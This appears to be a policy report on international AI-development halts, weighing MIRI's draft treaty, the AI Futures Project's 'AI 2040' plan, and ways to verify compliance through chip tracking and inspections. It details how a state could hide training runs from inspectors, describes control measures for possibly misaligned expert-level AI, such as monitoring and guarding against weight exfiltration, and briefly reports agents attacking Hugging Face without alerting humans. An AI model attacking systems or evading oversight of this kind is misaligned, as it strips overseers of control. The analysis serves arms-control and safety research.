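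The threefold figure is now probably too low. It comes from Ho and colleagues' study of models from 2012 to 2023, which looked mainly at the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data, and predicts about 20-fold for the following year. Critics in the online discussion of the paper objected that a few unusually wasteful models had inflated the result. The reply was that capability levels without those models still showed falls of 16- to 26-fold.

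Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly estimates how much models improve each year on a fixed training budget, and its estimates differ by a factor of 16.

The largest training runs have passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's limit. The table shows how long it would take, if research continued freely, for a legal 10²⁴-FLOP run to match today's 10²⁶-FLOP models. In the same period, a run of 10²² FLOP, the threshold below which the treaty requires no reporting, would come to match today's 10²⁴-FLOP models.

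| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Years until it has fallen a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 1.1 |

But a cap on compute might slow algorithmic progress too. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many measured gains depend on scale. In one comparison, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress comes from a few methods that work better in larger runs, the gains should shrink once runs stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency would then improve only 2.23-fold a year for runs of about 10²³ FLOP, but warns that this figure is extrapolated from experiments 100,000 times smaller.

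Better data may matter more than better algorithms, and a cap would do less to slow improvements in data. One early language model, trained using a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the compute. Because the treaty leaves today's large models running, people could use them to train small ones. This would mostly help small models catch up with existing systems rather than overtake them. The draft allows restrictions on data generation, but these would be difficult to enforce because a model's ordinary answers can also serve as training data.

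### Enforcement and withdrawal

Members would first use export controls, diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans against a country or group that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. The attacker would have to publicly explain its target and purpose and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would agree not to retaliate. Abecassis compares the arrangement to the defensive coalitions that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

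The draft is less convincing about a violation by the United States or China. The council needs consensus to order a surprise inspection or to find that someone broke the rules, so either country could block action against itself. The other could still attack on its own authority, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country might start the war that the treaty's supporters hope to avoid. The treaty therefore depends on much the same threat of sabotage between the two countries as Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence plan. The treaty's regular inspections would at least make a false alarm less likely.

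A violator could also act quickly, because the treaty leaves existing chips in place. With 100,000 H100s, a country could complete a 10²⁶-FLOP run in about twelve days. If governments instead destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on detecting violations.

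A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and other members could still attack it later if it resumed work. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues don't claim these terms would restrain every country. They left a stronger option out of the draft, a set of switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI centres.

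### Starting and ending the halt

Scher and colleagues expect governments to approach the treaty in stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Next they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems, and notify each other before large training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them. The incident channel that the two countries agreed to set up in September 2026 resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but giving a rival advance notice of training runs would be a much bigger concession.

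Once the treaty took effect, inspectors would start with the largest sites. They would monitor groups of chips equivalent to more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10 and more than 100 by day 100. Bringing the remaining groups under monitoring would take up to two years. This timetable, from an appendix, conflicts with the treaty's text, which gives countries 120 days to register and consolidate every group above the limit.

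The halt would have no fixed end. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting it:

- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they take on.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning a superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous models.
- A cautious, globally monitored project is ready to do the development.

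Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

Calls for a pause often lack conditions for ending it. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* (June 2026), Jungpil Hahn complains that Anthropic described a pause but not what would end it. Anthropic had acknowledged that a credible pause needs a trigger, an end and someone to judge both. Hahn argues that without conditions for resuming, a pause is "merely a deferral".

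The MIRI draft does better than this, because it names possible conditions for resuming and gives the decision to the council. But the conditions are too vague to settle whether to resume, since they don't specify how many years of success would count, on which problems, or how many experts would have to agree. Researchers might also struggle to build a convincing record without training the stronger systems on which they would need to show success. And because the council can change the treaty only by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt after the other was satisfied.

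The formula at the start of the report treats leakage as a constant yearly rate, but in a very long halt under this treaty, leakage would probably rise as secret training became cheaper. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might eventually have to choose between the risk of a hidden project and the risk of building superintelligence themselves. They think even a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially, though it might not be long enough to solve alignment.

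### Political will

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet want this treaty. MIRI replies that political will often seems absent until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure creates it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, which was roughly this kind of near miss. The American and Chinese governments have since agreed to talk regularly about AI, which makes the objection a little weaker than it was in 2025, but they have not agreed to limit training.

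Hahn thinks competition between the two countries makes complying with a pause "strategically irrational for either party". That is true if each expects to gain by racing, but not if their leaders come to believe that the winner would probably die too. MIRI's whole plan depends on persuading them of this.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects that waiting for their minds to change will make it harder to win support for a halt, as economies come to depend on AI and investors bet on further progress. AI companies will also have more money and influence to oppose a halt.

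### Harm to science

Hahn points out that arms control succeeded by managing weapons, without pausing physics research. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but say it is unavoidable for AI because better algorithms can replace chips. The nuclear comparison supports them on this point, since nuclear weapons require scarce uranium or plutonium however well people understand physics, while better algorithms could eventually make ordinary computers sufficient for superintelligence.

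The claim that the harm outside AI could be negligible is less persuasive. The treaty restricts advances in making AI chips, and some of the same manufacturing processes also produce phone chips. In the United States, a ban on publishing research would also raise constitutional questions. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even privately, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates freedom of speech.

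### Surveillance and authoritarian abuse

Governments would enforce the research limits by interviewing AI researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. An authoritarian government could use the same powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues argue that having no treaty would be worse, because they expect a private company would then build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it if it is aligned. They propose to limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, sharing control between countries and making the system transparent.

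This reply works only for people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon. Anyone who expects it in fifty years would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant concentration of power. The treaty would itself concentrate some power by giving Washington and Beijing a veto over who may train large models or obtain AI chips.

The surveillance required would also grow as algorithms became more efficient. Inspectors would have to watch smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable and might be impossible. Higher estimates of algorithmic progress have strengthened this objection since 2025.

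### How technical change could defeat the treaty

Scher and colleagues believed the treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it in 2025, but conceded that technical change could make it ineffective. That objection has strengthened more than any other in 2026.

The treaty controls training much more tightly than use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. In August 2025, running existing models seemed safe because they did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. A year later, Barnett still considered existing models safe enough to run. But if METR's guess that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration is even roughly right, a halt that left such models running would also leave much of the capacity for AI research in place. Governments can interview a few thousand human researchers,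 but that would do little to stop copies of a model from working on better algorithms at an undeclared site.

Governments also could not reliably withdraw a dangerous model. Barnett notes that developers make many copies during ordinary training and that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. The leading downloadable models take up about one terabyte, and sixteen H100 chips have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring may be able to run one. Downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a treaty that came too late to stop a dangerous model might have to control how people used AI even on small machines.

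The treaty is also vulnerable to training spread across many sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s, linked with no loss of efficiency, could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days at 40% utilisation. Real networks lose some efficiency, though AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the loss. The treaty would count the linked groups as a single illegal one, but inspectors would first have to discover the connection. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have already been smuggled into China, so the chips for such a project may already be outside official records.

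Barnett considers algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, and the spread of chips difficult to reverse. Since nobody can tell in advance when a treaty would become unworkable, he recommends steps that governments could take before they decide whether they want one. They could track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and keep chip manufacturing in a few countries. These steps would cost far less than a halt, but they would do little about algorithmic progress, which is weakening the limits fastest.

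## Verifying that training has stopped

A country that stops training large models has to know whether its rival has stopped too. It needs to find out where the rival's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether researchers are still working on forbidden methods.

Someone could cheat by misreporting a training run as something harmless, using spare capacity at a known data centre without reporting it, or building a secret data centre. A check that catches one of these can miss the others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses features built into AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies.

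### Finding the chips

Because few companies can make advanced AI chips, governments could use **supply-chain records** to count the chips as they leave the factory and follow each sale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread a training run over many sites.

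Governments already keep some of these records for export controls, but the records have obvious gaps. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that people are smuggling computers containing its chips into China. *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that he blamed bad actors in a complex supply chain and that the senators did not accept this. If he is right, even the manufacturer loses track of some chips after it sells them.

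**Power and satellite monitoring** can find large sites, and intelligence agencies already have these tools. With cooling, 100,000 H100s need roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and a site that size is hard to hide from a satellite or a grid operator. But 5,000 chips need only about 7 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a factory or an ordinary data centre. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers, since inspectors can use them to decide where to go but can't see from them what the computers inside are doing.

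Scher and Thiergart think **on-site inspections** could begin immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to check that none were removed. They would need the host country's permission, and they would miss any site they did not know about. They would also have to arrive with little warning, because a server with eight H100s weighs only about 130 kilograms, and staff who knew the date of a visit could remove incriminating servers beforehand.

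### Telling training from use

If a halt lets people keep using existing models, inspectors have to do more than count chips. The same chips can train a model or run a finished one, so inspectors also have to determine which of the two the chips are being used for.

Power consumption can help reveal whether chips are training a model, because chips that train a model together tend to work in step, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. But an operator can add dummy work to disguise the pattern, and Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to classify work by its power use if a determined state were trying to hide it. They think the method might work if inspectors also had temporary access to the code, which would let them learn the power pattern of each kind of work on those machines.

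They are more hopeful about limits on the connections between chips. During training, chips repeatedly exchange updates to all of a model's weights. A finished model mostly sends out text, which is far less data. Inspectors could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

Suppose a model has 100 billion weights, the update to each weight takes two bytes, and the outside connection carries one megabyte a second. One full exchange of updates would take more than two days, and a training run needs thousands of exchanges. The same connection could carry well over 100,000 words of text a second.

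Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. It is still a proposal, and it has three weaknesses:

- Engineers can compress the updates. If they compressed them a thousandfold, each exchange in the example would take about three minutes.
- A group can train a model without outside help. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a new model, in about 230 days.
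- In reinforcement learning, much of the computing goes into having a model attempt tasks. The attempts are mostly text, so an isolated group could produce them for a training run elsewhere and appear to be serving customers.

### Checks built into chips

A chip could report its location by using a secret digital key to sign replies to servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message and gets the chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away but can't make it seem closer.

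The weak point is the chip's key, because a smuggler who extracted it could leave a small device in Singapore to answer the servers while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A chip's location also gives no information about what it is computing.

Chips could keep a record of their work too. Some already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software, and Confidential Computing, which protects a program and its data from the owner of the machine. Companies use these features for ordinary cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues think that they could eventually give the most complete view of how people use AI chips, but that today's versions have severe security problems, including one side's distrust of some suppliers. Replacing insecure chips could take years.

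Another possibility is to put a secure processor next to each existing chip. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and control which other chips the chip communicates with. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also propose network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. They acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against a serious attacker.

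### American chip-security legislation

Location checks are the closest to widespread use because the United States wants them for its own export controls. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. On 3 December 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The Chip Security Act is therefore likely to become law, but it hasn't yet.

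The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips abroad, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The department could choose signals that show a chip's location, but it could also settle for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits have to be random or at very short notice. The bill's wording doesn't rule out such audits, so a lot depends on what the department requires.

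The industry disagrees about whether location tracking is feasible. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls Nvidia's representatives reacting in conversation with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

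Nvidia's recent conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for confirming the identity and location of chips, so that the Commerce Department can audit them (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026)). The software is already on the market, but the customers who agree to install it are probably not the ones hiding chips. Nobody has published a test of how it performs when a government tries to spoof it.

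The bill would also provide only part of the verification a treaty needs. It covers chips outside the United States and serves only the US government. China would want to check American data centres, and it would be very unlikely to rely on American software to do so. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market. Both governments would be more likely to accept a device they had tested together.

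### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can also check an operator's account of what its chips did. The operator keeps a register of every job, with the code, the data and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors choose a short stretch of a job at random and rerun it from one saved copy. If the result matches the next saved copy, the record for that stretch is probably true. They then add up the chip-hours of all the declared jobs to see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden training run.

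Checking a developer's account by repeating part of the computation is still a proposal, though some of its parts are in place. Repeating a small sample takes little computing, but two rivals would need a computing centre that both trusted not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Tiny differences in the order of calculations can change a result, so inspectors also need to know how much mismatch can occur without cheating. An operator might also invent code and data that pass the test while concealing what the chips really did. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved research problem.

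### A hidden run in a large data centre

Suppose the operator of a site with 100,000 H100-class chips has promised to run only existing models but secretly uses 5% of the chips for training. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips perform 5,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just under six days. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, they take 2.3 days.

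Monthly inspections would be far too infrequent, because the operator could finish the six-day run, copy the model to a portable drive and delete the evidence weeks before anyone arrived. Inspectors visiting on random days would have to come about two days in five to have a 95% chance of being there during the run, and they would then have to recognise the training when they saw it. This is why Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access at first.

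Adding up the site's total work to find hidden training requires great accuracy. The operator could report that all 100,000 chips ran existing models at 38% utilisation, when 95,000 did that work at 40% and the other 5,000 trained a new model. The totals would match, because 95% of 40 is 38. A power meter would be little help, since every chip was supposed to be busy. To catch this, inspectors would have to know that the declared work should have run at 40%, not 38%. Estimating the right figure for a given job and set of machines is another of Baker and colleagues' open problems.

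Random samples are more promising. If inspectors could reliably tell what a chip was doing, they would need to examine only 59 chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the hidden 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. Smaller hidden shares require larger samples but also give inspectors more time.

| Hidden share of the site | Chips | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation | Sample needed for a 95% chance of detection |
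|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 6 days | 59 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 29 days | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 10 months | 2,995 |

The operator could respond by using the whole site for seven hours instead of a twentieth of it for six days. Inspectors who looked only at what the chips were doing when they arrived would probably miss those seven hours, so they need a continuous record to sample from. Seven hours is about 1% of a month, so a random sample of around 300 chip-hours from a month's record would have a 95% chance of including some of the forbidden work.

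Checking 300 chip-hours takes little compute, but false alarms are a serious problem. If the check wrongly flagged 1% of samples from an honest site, it would have a 95% chance of raising at least one false alarm there. Inspectors could recheck the flagged samples by a different method, but they would need to do so within days to stop a run. A government that had received false alarms every month might also ignore a real one.

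Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers to detect uses of thousands of chips over several months. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to verify because a training run can exceed it in days. A higher limit would give inspectors more time, since 5,000 hidden chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

None of these methods would detect a researcher who worked out a better training algorithm on a whiteboard. Inspectors would have to learn about such work from people. They could interview staff separately and compare their answers, and governments could pay and protect employees who reported violations. Both methods need little new technology and can also uncover secret chips or false records.

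Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are, and how well they can lie. Better lie detectors might help, but a government could also use them against dissidents. Interviews and whistleblowers are probably more likely to expose a large secret data centre, which needs builders, engineers and suppliers, than work on a new algorithm, which may need only a few loyal researchers.

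AI could reduce the number of people involved even further by doing the research itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models with a few years of work, but could be as hard as alignment in general for much stronger models. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face is known to have alerted a human, which gives little reason for optimism.

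### What arms control suggests

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its bioweapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

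An insider did reveal the truth, but only 14 years after the treaty took effect. Many of the programme's employees knew only their own part of it, and those who knew more had good reason to fear the state. A whistleblower programme in a closed country might take just as long to expose a hidden training run, which could be over in a week.

Treaties with inspections have a better record. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection. Each side also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

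Inspectors can still fail if they see only what a government declares. Iraq ran a secret uranium-enrichment programme in the 1980s while international inspectors visited its declared nuclear sites. The inspectors learned the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. An AI agreement would therefore need to give inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors don't always have to find the violation itself, since others can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

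AI chips are easier to monitor than biological weapons because a large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial.

Chips are in one way harder to monitor than missiles. Inspectors can identify a banned missile by what it is and count it, but the same chip can do both permitted and forbidden work, so they would have to check how it is used. Those checks may expose a company's code, data or models, and Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

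Algorithms are harder to monitor than any of these. A research team can test many ideas on a few chips and send the result abroad in a short message, without needing a factory. Verifying a research ban would therefore be much more like verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention than with a missile treaty.

### Is verification close enough to start?

Scher and Thiergart think governments with the political will could likely verify many AI agreements, even if they needed to very soon. They also say that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research. Both can be true because physical access can often replace technology. A government that lets foreign inspectors live at its data centres needs fewer sophisticated verification devices than one that wants to keep them out.

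Verification is easiest if the chips are off. Inspectors can read a power meter and seal a server without knowing anything about the software. As a fallback, Scher and colleagues' draft requires operators to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot check well enough. Customers then lose whatever those chips were doing for them. Much of the research on verification is about how to reduce that loss by letting permitted work continue.

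Verification could work for a pause of a few months at the largest known sites. Two governments could count the chips, switch off some of them, limit connections between the others and keep inspectors there around the clock. A determined cheat might still get something past the inspectors, but would have to do it quickly and with many witnesses. Verifying a halt lasting decades, with limits as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, would be much harder, especially if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a cheat needs.

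The timing of verification work also matters. The chip bill could take a year after enactment to have any effect, and even an optimistic schedule for secure processors has to include extra time for manufacturing and installation. If AI replaces the best human researchers in 2027, a government that waits for a crisis before developing these tools will have to rely on power meters and inspectors.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. A company could lend part of a data centre to two teams, one of which would try to hide a small training run while the other looked for it. This would require no treaty and would show how often inspectors missed a run and how often they accused an honest operator. Companies could gain related experience by publishing how they allocate their computing power or by letting evaluators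 work inside the company.

Such trials would not reveal how many chips are already missing. Even the low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate of chips smuggled into China equals the number at the entire site in the example. Governments that wanted to start now would have to search for the missing chips and decide how many they could tolerate not finding.

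## The plan to delay superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how the United States and China could hold back superintelligence until 2040 while AI keeps improving. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The recommended deal is Plan A, and an explainer by Timewell lists the alternatives the group also sketched: sabotaging China's projects (Plan B), spending some of the American lead on safety (Plan C), racing at full speed (Plan D) and halting indefinitely (Plan S).

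### How the deal would work

In the scenario, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it cannot control AI while racing China, so it proposes joint regulation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the plan, argues that China might accept because it has similar fears and, being behind, would benefit from an enforced tie. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat.

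As Astral Codex Ten and *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, describe it, there would be five steps:

1. Both governments declare their AI chips and stop new training runs, but people can go on using existing models.
2. Inspectors from both countries watch the few factories that make advanced chips, which may sell only to licensed customers.
3. Investigators trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project thinks they could find 98.5% of the chips.
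4. After long negotiations, training resumes in those centres. A ceiling limits how capable new models may be, and both countries raise it at the same rate.
5. In the mid-2030s they stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and put those systems to work on alignment.

Several companies in several countries would advance together, so that no single project could get far enough ahead to dominate the others. They would also publish almost all their research. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this openness the main mechanism for deciding what the regulations should be. Publishing would also weaken the motive to race, because competitors could use a company's expensive discoveries for free.

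If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the AI chips that the other had built since signing it, for example with remote kill switches. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, and it is meant to stop either country from stockpiling chips while the deal holds and then suddenly racing ahead. But nobody could withdraw the published algorithms, so a new race would start with fewer chips and much better algorithms.

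Publishing those methods would also help anyone who had hidden chips. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that open algorithms could defeat limits on large clusters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project calculates that a secret effort using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. That figure must depend heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Algorithms would have to become 67 times as efficient for 1.5% of the chips to do what all of them can do today. This would take just under four years at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues assumed for their treaty, and less than two years at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. Matching today's AI is still a long way from an intelligence explosion, and the declared projects would be advancing as well.

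### The years at human level

The developers would not need to trust the expert-level systems at first. They would keep the systems in data centres with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would check everyone for portable drives on the way out. AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor each one and refer anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately train some misaligned models under tight control, to learn what such models try to do and whether they could escape.

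Once the developers had some confidence in these systems, they could run enormous numbers of them. Astral Codex Ten envisions tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work, which might produce a new kind of AI that people can prove things about. When people were very sure the systems were aligned, around 2040, they would give them the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments continued to make policy. No one would build superintelligence before then. If the systems advised waiting until 2100, Astral Codex Ten says people should wait.

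Astral Codex Ten gives this stage about ten years, but the period from the mid-2030s to 2040 is only about five.

It is also unclear how high the capability ceiling should be. The project's safety roadmap, written for the shorter Plan C, sets it at the least capable AI that could take over the safety research, and *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* calls the reasons for stopping there "pretty fuzzy". The harder the conceptual part of alignment research is for AI, the more capable the systems would have to be before they could take over the research, and the more dangerous they might be by then. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors concedes that making AI good enough at philosophy for the handover is "a big concern" that the group should have considered more carefully. The author's main answer is that many people would have years to make progress using roughly human-level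 systems.

### An economy that doubles every year

Plan A slows AI only compared with an intelligence explosion. Rodriguez and Cox report that it caps economic growth at one doubling a year, whereas an economy growing at 3% takes about 23 years to double. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which according to Astral Codex Ten starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

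These numbers are hard to believe, especially for anyone who agrees with Kapoor and colleagues that people and organisations change slowly. They are also hard to reconcile with one another. The dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles annually would grow only fourfold. Paying $1.6 million to each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly 18 times what the country now produces in a year. The plan ties the dividend to the supply of computing power and adjusts it for steep deflation, so the dollar amounts are hard to compare with today's money. Even so, the figures are better read as illustrations of great wealth than as forecasts.

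Growth this fast might be politically necessary, although the safety argument doesn't depend on it. Under the plan, voters would have to accept mass unemployment in return for a share of the wealth. If AI took the jobs and the wealth came later or went to fewer people, governments could lose public support for the deal just as the most capable systems arrived.

The plan would confine AI-driven industry to special zones that all parties monitor, to keep growth from starting another arms race. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as the Chinese one.

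### Slow progress or a full stop

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A have opposite strengths and weaknesses. The treaty would restrict research and hold new models back, while Plan A would publish the research and let models improve for most of a decade.

A hidden project is more dangerous during a full stop than while declared projects keep advancing. Suppose someone conceals 100,000 chips. If declared projects continue with far more chips, the hidden project will probably stay behind them, and governments will have better AI to defend themselves with. If everyone else has stopped, the hidden project could eventually build the most capable system in the world.

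The sudden collapse of an agreement is more dangerous if the agreement allows slow progress than if it halts progress. If the collapse came in 2036, developers under MIRI's halt would resume from systems not much better than those they had when the halt began, while developers under Plan A would resume from systems as good as the best human experts. If Cotra is right about how quickly superintelligence could follow expert-level systems, there might be very little time to negotiate a replacement for Plan A.

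Plan A would also keep potentially misaligned expert-level AI systems running for years. Its data centres would be far better guarded than OpenAI's July tests, but they would have to contain far more capable systems, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that there would be millions to billions of them.

How long the deal would last therefore matters a lot. Astral Codex Ten calls collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and compares two precedents. The American and Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A deal signed in 2028 would have to hold for 12 years. With a 5% chance of collapse each year, it would have a 54% chance of reaching 2040, and with a 10% chance, only 28%. Few rival governments have kept a demanding agreement that reliably. But both sides would benefit from continued progress, which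 would give them a reason to stay in the deal that they would not have under a full stop.

The plan also depends on political conditions that do not yet exist in the United States. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that political leaders would have to accept by about 2028 that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable. The same reader thinks a government that believed superintelligence was near would take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

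### Starting with American companies

In August the group turned to what the United States could do alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, roughly in order of difficulty:

- A temporary pause, in which companies have to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies publish. About 5% would be left for making AI more capable.
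- A delay before companies may use a new model for AI research, perhaps nine months.
- A ceiling on the risk that each company may create, which outside assessors would estimate.

Much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a regulator would struggle to tell which purpose a given piece of work served. Requiring companies to publish what they do with their safety allocation would reduce this problem. They would have little reason to use the allocation for capabilities, because they would pay for the work and their competitors would share the results. Some of it would still go to capability research. The project assumes this research would be worth another 5% of computing power, which would double the amount effectively left for capabilities.

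The nine-month delay would have the greatest effect when progress was fastest. If models improve slowly, one that is nine months old is nearly as useful as a new one. In an intelligence explosion, each generation helps to build the next within weeks, and the delay would prevent this. Four generations, each built with the help of the one before, would take at least 27 months. Sceptics of recursive self-improvement could also accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow progress only slightly.

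A limit on shares of computing power gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak, but the project would prefer to use that time later, when systems are more dangerous and also more useful for safety work. A risk ceiling could allow faster progress early on and slower progress near the end. It could also reward companies for using safer methods that they would otherwise reject as expensive. But it depends on assessors who can measure the risk and resist pressure from companies, and a government could use their judgements to punish a company it disliked.

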